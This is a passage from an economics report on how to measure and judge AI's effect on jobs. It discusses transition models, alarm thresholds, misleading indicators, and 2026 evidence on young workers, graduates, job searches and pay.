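An assessor also needs to know how long a transition will last. *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2020) shows how to estimate its length from the first years of data.

In their model, a new technology raises pay in the occupations that use it. Older workers can move into those occupations only if the skills they already have transfer, while people starting work can choose skills to suit the technology. If older workers can't move, pay in those occupations stays high, which attracts even more young people. The economy then adjusts mainly as one generation replaces another, which takes decades.

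The assessor therefore measures how much the share of older workers in growing occupations has risen, and how much more the share of younger workers has risen. Suppose these occupations employ 20 per cent of each age group at first. If five years later they employ 28 per cent of older workers and 30 per cent of younger ones, skills transfer easily and the transition should be fast. If they employ 21 per cent of older workers and 34 per cent of younger ones, it will probably be slow and unequal. Cheaper training for the young also widens the gap between the age groups, but it doesn't affect how many older workers move at first, so using both measures helps to identify the cause.

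*Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (2024) compares two American episodes, using census data on men. After 1900, factory innovations drew workers of all ages into manufacturing occupations. By 1940, the response among men under 30 was only 21 per cent larger than among older men. After 1980, computing quickly raised pay in the occupations that used it most, but employment in those occupations grew only after 2000, and the response was 124 per cent larger among younger men than among older men. In the paper's model, generations already at work in 1980 could expect to miss half of the eventual shift in employment.

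Older workers' tasks in other jobs were more similar to manufacturing work in 1900 than to computing work in 1980, which helps explain the difference, though Adão and colleagues don't claim that it explains all of it. An assessor could compare tasks in this way before anyone moves.

A technology can also spread quickly while workers adjust slowly. Between 2000 and 2009, the share of German households with broadband access rose from zero to over 90 per cent. Adão and colleagues compared districts where the old telephone network allowed early adoption with districts where adoption came later. Broadband increased younger workers' employment in occupations that rely on analysis and personal interaction, but had little effect on older workers' employment in those occupations.

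These early signs are a poor guide to the end state because inequality is highest before new generations arrive with the right skills. When Adão and colleagues fitted their 2020 model to the German data, the average welfare gain across generations was about 50 per cent larger than the first effects implied, and the increase in inequality was about 50 per cent smaller. An assessor who projects the first five years forward will therefore be too pessimistic about later cohorts, even if the first cohort's losses are real.

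The method needs changes for AI. Everyone in the model works a fixed amount, so nobody loses a job or leaves the labour force. Young people can also always enter the growing occupations. If AI does beginners' work, young people may disappear from an occupation either because they chose something better or because firms stopped hiring them, and the occupation's employment figures would look the same in both cases. The assessor has to check whether they found other work, and at what pay.

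### Setting thresholds in advance

Survey figures vary by chance, so an assessor who reacts to every rise will often be reacting to noise. Suppose a survey includes 1,000 people from one exposed occupation, where unemployment is normally 4 per cent. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between the survey's figure and the true rate, is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. How often chance alone triggers a response depends on the threshold the assessor sets.

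| Alarm if measured unemployment exceeds | False alarm in one unharmed group | At least one false alarm in 20 unharmed groups | Chance of noticing a true rise to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 20% | 99% | 80% |
| 5.0% | 5% | 62% | 50% |
| 5.5% | 0.6% | 12% | 20% |

No threshold in the table works well. The lowest almost guarantees a false alarm somewhere, and the highest misses four out of five harmed groups.

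Averaging four years of independent surveys halves the standard error to 0.3 points. An alarm set at 4.5 per cent would then go off falsely 5 per cent of the time and catch 95 per cent of true rises to 5 per cent. But in Levy Yeyati's fast scenario, AI goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual adoption in 4.4 years, so an alarm that needs four years of data would come after most of the displacement had happened.

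A two-stage procedure is better. The assessor sets the first alarm at 4.5 per cent, then immediately surveys 9,000 people in any group that crosses it, which cuts the standard error to 0.2 percentage points. If the second estimate must also exceed 4.5 per cent, the procedure still detects 79 per cent of true rises to 5 per cent, but an unharmed group fails both tests about once in 800 times. In a typical year, about four of 20 unharmed groups would need the larger survey. The 1848 Act also used a threshold followed by an inquiry, but the first stage took seven years and the second was optional.

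With only one survey, the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a harmed group than to raise a false alarm. If one group in ten is harmed, an alarm at 4.5 per cent is better than one at 5.0 per cent when a miss is more than about five times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who scores by the worst-off group will usually think it is. For someone who scores by the end state, a missed loss matters only if it does lasting damage.

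A recession can also set off these alarms, so the assessor should measure how much more unemployment has risen in exposed groups than in less exposed ones. That comparison is noisy even for large groups. Using the main American household survey, Meng and Chen estimate that the gap changed by 0.21 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.19 points, even with 38 months of data.

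The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nobody has been harmed. Employed Americans used generative AI for only 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. Meng and Chen find that, under their assumptions, two comparisons that showed no clear job losses can't rule out that all the saved time became lower employment. They recommend publishing the hours people use AI in each occupation alongside the employment figures, so that readers can tell how large an effect to expect.

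The assessor should publish the groups to be tracked, the threshold for action and the planned response before the data arrive. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they chose some of their cutoffs and weights after seeing the relevant results. A government that has promised help above a threshold would be more tempted to adjust the definitions.

### How indicators mislead

AI exposure is useful for deciding which workers to watch, but only pay, hiring and exits show whether they have lost anything. Although people often read exposure as a forecast of job loss, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) rejects it as a measure of harm, partly because it doesn't distinguish workers whom AI helps from those it replaces, and in many cases it seems to go with higher wages. The measure that Meng and Chen use gives full weight to tasks that people hand over to AI and half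 weight to tasks where AI assists them. A job can therefore score high because its holders use AI a lot, even if they are thriving.

Average pay at a firm can rise because it has stopped hiring juniors. Suppose an accounting firm employs ten seniors on $100,000 and ten juniors on $50,000. It lets AI do the juniors' work and doesn't replace them when they leave. Average pay rises from $75,000 to $100,000 without a raise or a layoff. Anyone who judges the firm by average pay will think its workers are doing well and miss the ten graduates who would have started there and are now looking for work.

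Firms' explanations of layoffs are unreliable because firms may overstate or understate the role of AI. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may call layoffs caused by AI a reorganisation. Regulators would learn more from headcounts and new hires by occupation, including contractors, than from the reasons firms give.

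An indicator also becomes less reliable once money or reputations depend on it. An official who measured British poverty by spending on poor relief could have reported a fall in poverty after 1834, when Parliament made relief harder to get. A modern government could lower its count of displaced workers in the same way, by tightening the rules on who may register. If it pays training companies for every person who finds work within six months, the companies will favour applicants who would have found work anyway. Independent statisticians should therefore run a separate survey of displaced workers that has no effect on anyone's budget, and compare it regularly with the official count.

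## Reading the indicators available in late 2026

American payroll and government data up to autumn 2026 show no wave of job losses from AI, but they do show fewer young people getting work in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, and longer job searches for people who become unemployed in those occupations. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Hardly anyone is measuring health, lasting exit from work, or what happens to the same people over several years.

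### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which was revised in August. The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do.

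Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

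Firms were hiring fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but young people already in those jobs weren't losing or leaving them any faster than before. Employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, an AI system made by Anthropic, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

Education is the hardest factor to allow for, because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. The smaller figure is better if something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI is best at knowledge people learn from textbooks, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

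The gap is also much larger in the payroll sample than in national data. From 2022 to 2024, it was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 5.5 to a gain of 1.1. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, attributes most of the difference to education, health care and public administration, and part of it to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Applying the 19 per cent figure to the whole country therefore probably overstates the loss.

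Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that the slowdown began too early for AI to have caused it. Vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of that year. On their account, employment then shrank because firms weren't replacing workers who left through normal turnover. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening for more than three years, long after interest rates peaked.

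That reply is weaker than it looks, because after a single lasting cut in hiring, the number of workers in a four-year age band keeps falling for four years. Suppose a firm hires 100 people aged 22 every year and counts them as young until they turn 26, so it has 400 young workers. In November 2022 it cuts hiring to 80 a year and keeps it there. It has about 13 per cent fewer young workers by July 2025 and about 18 per cent fewer by June 2026, close to the real shortfalls of 15 and 19 per cent.

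So the widening since 2025 is not evidence that AI's effect is growing. But hiring has stayed low throughout, and AI is a more likely cause than interest rates, which have since come down. In the example, the number of young workers stops falling in late 2026, so if the actual gap keeps widening through 2027, a one-off cut in hiring can no longer explain it.

### New graduates

Payroll records cover only people with jobs. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the Current Population Survey, the main American household survey, which also includes people without jobs. It looks at people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and compares June, July and August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years. Using the same months matters because graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points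 higher in summer.

Unemployment among young graduates did not jump in summer 2026, and it didn't rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting young graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

This is good evidence against a collapse in graduate employment, but a household survey can easily miss a moderate loss. Suppose the survey reaches a different 1,000 graduates each summer and 8 per cent are unemployed. The estimated change from one summer to the next has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a true rise of one point would usually go undetected.

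*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, groups graduates by major. Among those with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because graduates had moved into lower-paying sectors. Overall employment figures can understate such losses. If a fifth of all graduates had these majors, a five-point fall among them would lower employment for graduates as a whole by one point. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop loses a good deal of income without ever being unemployed. However, the same majors also suffered when technology firms stopped expanding, so some of the decline may not be due to AI.

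### Longer job searches

For people who have already worked, the main change is that finding the next job takes longer. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November commentary from the Cleveland Fed (a regional branch of the US central bank), found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in these occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not leaving their jobs faster. Statistics like these normally classify unemployed people by their last job, so they leave out graduates who have never had one.

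Two August briefs from the Richmond Fed suggest how much of the slowdown AI could explain. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found that job-finding rates fell most among people with stable work histories and people from occupations exposed to AI. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers account for about half of the national decline since mid-2023. Whatever slowed hiring for those workers probably slowed it for exposed workers too, so AI's direct share is likely to be less than half. AI could also have contributed indirectly, if people from exposed occupations now compete for other jobs.

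Unemployed mid-career graduates are having unusual difficulty finding work. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), 1.1 per cent of the labour force had been unemployed for at least six months in September 2026, about the same as a year earlier. But among unemployed mid-career workers with four or more years of college, 29 per cent had been looking that long, compared with 22 per cent in 2018–19. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026) reports an especially large fall in job finding among prime-age and college-educated unemployed people, which is unusual when the economy is growing. Both banks group people by age and education rather than by AI exposure, so this is indirect evidence of AI's effects.

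In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldman Sachs's findings that workers displaced by AI take about five weeks longer to find a job and that those aged 35 and over are hurt most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find hardly any job loss at those ages, but they count all workers, most of whom have kept their jobs, so the few who lose one may still do badly.

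### Claims, vacancies and missing jobs

Layoffs show up in unemployment insurance claims within weeks. In *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) match claimants' occupations to two measures of exposure, one of potential AI use and one of observed use. They found no statewide surge in claims up to May 2026, and no significant rise in exposed workers' share of claims compared with before the pandemic. Claims did rise after 2022 among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in technology industries. Claims were still high in May in many of these groups.

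The September update shows some improvement. The three-month average of new claims from highly exposed occupations fell by 4.4 per cent to about 49,900 on the first measure, and by 9.1 per cent to about 65,300 on the second. Claims in September alone were up slightly on August, though within the usual range. The tracker's main weakness is that it misses people who were never hired, because they have no lost job to claim for. The concentration of claims in the Bay Area is as consistent with the end of a technology boom as with an effect of AI.

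Hyman and colleagues note that their statewide result agrees with estimates from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, which used the national household survey and found no link between AI exposure and unemployment. They and Kaymak were looking for a small effect in noisy data, so their results may not conflict, although they appear to. Meng and Chen's estimate from the household survey was too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a noticeable one.

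The largest figure in the debate is a shortfall of 1.5 million US white-collar jobs, estimated by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports their finding that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, when growth at the 2005–19 pace would have produced 33.4 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers never hired the missing 1.5 million workers.

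The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the shortfall of 1.5 million depends on the assumed trend. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 anyway, for example because fewer people were reaching working age, the shortfall would be about 1.1 million smaller. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

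Evidence from job advertisements is mixed. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that New York Fed economists found little link between overall AI exposure and falling postings. Smith (2026) of the Dallas Fed concludes in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. These findings are compatible if AI reduces demand for some exposed jobs and raises it for others. AI use is spreading. Smith (2026) reports in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of firms in a Texas survey used AI in May 2026, up from 40 per cent two years earlier.

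### Pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Among people of all ages who stayed with the same firm, those in exposed jobs got somewhat slower raises. Base pay leaves out bonuses and shares, which make up much of what people earn in some highly exposed occupations.

Apollo, an investment firm, published nearly the opposite result. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found that real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent in highly exposed ones after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They didn't separate workers by age, so they could easily have missed a fall in employment limited to people in their early twenties. Their wage result is also doubtful, because it is strongest among the lowest paid, whose wages had risen unusually fast after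 the pandemic. Some of the later slowdown may have had nothing to do with AI.

### Evidence from outside the United States

Denmark links records of workers, pay and employers, so researchers there can follow small changes across the whole country. In 2025, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that AI adoption had little or no effect on Danish workers. *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) says that aggregate data don't yet show immediate displacement, citing a newer working paper from Denmark's central bank that uses monthly records. Similar averages would also show little change in the United States, so they don't rule out a loss among Danish beginners.

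The British evidence looks more like the American payroll data. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found less hiring of young, AI-exposed workers in both countries, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, which again raises the question of whether hiring fell too early for AI to be the cause.

### Why all of this can be true at once

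Most of these sources cover different groups of people. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 hold less than a tenth of the jobs, and 57 per cent of their jobs were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. The difference between an 11 per cent fall and a 10 per cent rise in those jobs is therefore less than 1.2 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the same period, which is more than enough to obscure that difference in the total.

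Studies of total employment in an industry can miss a fall in early-career hiring. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes one study, by Johnston and Makridis, in which sectors more exposed to AI gained jobs up to 2024, and another, by Tucker, in which exposed industries hired fewer people at the start of their careers. An accounting firm that is growing but has stopped recruiting trainees would fit both findings.

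Job searches can also get longer while the unemployment rate stays the same. If a share *s* of workers become unemployed each month and a share *f* of the unemployed find work, the unemployment rate settles at *s*/(*s* + *f*). With *s* at 1.2 per cent and *f* at 30 per cent, the rate is 3.8 per cent and the average search lasts 3.3 months. If *s* falls to 0.9 per cent and *f* to 22.5 per cent, the rate is still 3.8 per cent, but the average search lasts 4.4 months. Workers are then less likely to lose their jobs, but the unemployed are worse off because finding work takes longer.

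Fortune reported in May that Goldman Sachs saw less mismatch between workers and jobs than before the pandemic, which is also compatible with this. Low mismatch usually means that vacancies and jobseekers are in the same fields, but there may still be too few vacancies.

### Separating AI from other causes

Each rival explanation predicts something different from what we would expect if AI were the cause. The evidence in this table is for workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP records.

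| Cause | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Largest falls in rate-sensitive work, with recovery as rates drop | Adjusting for rate sensitivity leaves the gap at 18 points |
| Over-hiring after the pandemic | Falls mainly in technology, ending once staffing is back to normal | Gap remains without technology firms, and exposed jobs are now 17 points below their relative position in 2018–19 |
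| Remote work | Falls only in jobs people can do from home | Gap also appears in on-site jobs |
| Trade | Falls in industries that lose export sales or buy more from abroad | No direct test |
| AI | Largest falls among beginners and where people hand over whole tasks | Both patterns appear |

The first row is less decisive than it looks, because the measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries. Remote work also remains a possible explanation. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was also related to remote work.

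Trade could matter through tariffs or offshoring. Tariffs mainly affect firms that make or import goods, and they affect a firm's accountants and warehouse staff at the same time, so comparing jobs within the same firm would remove most of their effect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this, young workers' employment still tended to fall in the jobs most exposed to AI, but the size and precision of the estimates varied a lot between samples. Offshoring is harder to separate from AI's effect, since a company may move its customer support abroad and give the new staff AI tools in the same month. Bank tellers and receptionists are some evidence against offshoring as the main cause, because their work is highly exposed to AI but hard to send abroad. A proper test would need figures on what firms pay foreign contractors.

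The best evidence would come from firms that got AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, as when the old telephone network gave some German districts broadband first. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can mislead, because a firm may adopt it when it is already planning to grow or cut staff. A government that subsidises AI for small businesses could choose the first recipients by lottery and track everyone who works or applies for a job at those businesses.

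### Losses that nobody is tracking

None of these sources compares wages with productivity in exposed jobs. Steady pay is good news if output per worker is also steady, but would look like a small Engels' pause if output per worker has risen by 10 per cent. National statistics include labour's share of income, but they can't show which workers lost out.

The indicators do not cover health. To measure it, California would have to link unemployment claims to medical and death records. The state has access to the right expertise, because Till von Wachter, who helps run the California tracker, also co-wrote the study that found higher death rates among displaced workers in Pennsylvania.

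Lasting exit from the labour force is nearly as hard to detect. Long-term unemployment counts only people still looking for work, so the Minneapolis Fed's figure falls when someone gives up. People outside the labour force have also become less likely to find jobs, which is one warning sign. The San Francisco Fed attributes that decline mainly to younger and less educated people, groups that most AI trackers don't cover.

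Almost no tracker follows the same people for long. Someone who moves from an ADP client to another firm disappears from the payroll sample. The Census Bureau paper comes closest to following individuals, but its main results concern graduates' first jobs, and a bad first job matters less if people recover by 30. The American figures also exclude contractors abroad, such as the call-centre workers in Manila.

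### Plans to fill the gaps

In June 2026 the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute brought economists, civil servants and campaigners to Brussels to rank possible indicators. Goodger and Wierzbicka report four priorities: junior job vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, AI-driven changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of GDP.

The last of these would begin to supply the missing data on wages and productivity. Junior vacancies would give early warning, but AI has made job advertisements so easy to write that some employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling. The third measure works only if someone can already tell which changes AI has caused. Nothing on the list covers health, lasting exit from the workforce, or the same people over time, so the complete system could still fail to show what happened to Europe's displaced workers.

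Goodger and Wierzbicka want the European Commission's employment department to house a permanent monitoring unit, a counterpart to the UK's AI Economics Institute. It would work with Cedefop, the EU's vocational training agency, and the AI Office, and publish live dashboards instead of occasional reports. The Commission has so far promised an expert group that will look for better monitoring and early-warning tools. In the United States, Monroe (2026) has mapped the relevant federal data in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, and the Stanford and California dashboards already publish monthly updates.

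The most useful proposal is to require AI companies to give researchers access to usage data. People and firms may misreport their AI use in surveys. The companies know how much their products are used, but they benefit when customers believe that AI at work is inevitable. Anthropic does publish figures on how people use Claude, and the payroll study's best evidence about automation depends on them. But those figures cover only one company's users and don't identify their employers. If a statistical office could confidentially match usage to employment records, researchers could check whether hiring falls after a firm starts using AI heavily, and whether it was already falling beforehand.

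### Provisional verdicts

The scoring rules require different evidence, and today's readings are far more useful for some rules than for others. This table compares the first four years with a world without generative AI.

| Rule | Provisional verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| End state | None yet | – |
| Whole path, up to now | Small net gain | Low to moderate |
| Lowest level | Unknown | – |
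| Largest loss | Worse, because some exposed workers have lost | Moderate on direction, low on size |
| Strongest complaint | Unclear | Very low |

Someone who judges the transition only by its end state can learn little from steady total employment, since British averages in 1800 did not predict conditions in 1820 or 1870. The fall in junior hiring is more relevant, because a shortage of trained people could last long after the transition.

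A rough calculation supports the path verdict. Suppose AI has cost 1 per cent of workers a fifth of their consumption, a larger loss than the 13 per cent fall in exposed graduates' earnings. If everyone started with the same consumption and η is 1, a gain of about 0.22 per cent for everybody would offset the loss. In Meng and Chen's figures, AI saved employed Americans 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their working hours. A sixth of the lower figure would be enough if it reached people as cheaper or better goods and services. This calculation leaves out health effects, workers abroad and anything that happens later.

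To judge by the lowest level, an assessor would need to know how AI has affected the poorest people, and none of these sources is about them. The largest-loss verdict is more secure because it requires only one sizeable group that AI has harmed, and several independent sources point to young people in exposed occupations. Another group, such as displaced workers in their forties and fifties, may have lost more. Judging complaints requires knowing how much those workers have lost and how much other people, including patients, would have lost without AI, but there are no figures for either.

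The readings give even less evidence on whether a slower rollout would have been better, because no country has deliberately tried one. But slow job finding makes each further layoff more harmful, so both path and worst-off scoring favour expanding job placement and retraining now. The result under path scoring could also change quickly. If the affected group grew from 1 to 10 per cent of workers, the gain needed would be about 2.3 per cent, more than all the working time Americans reported saving.
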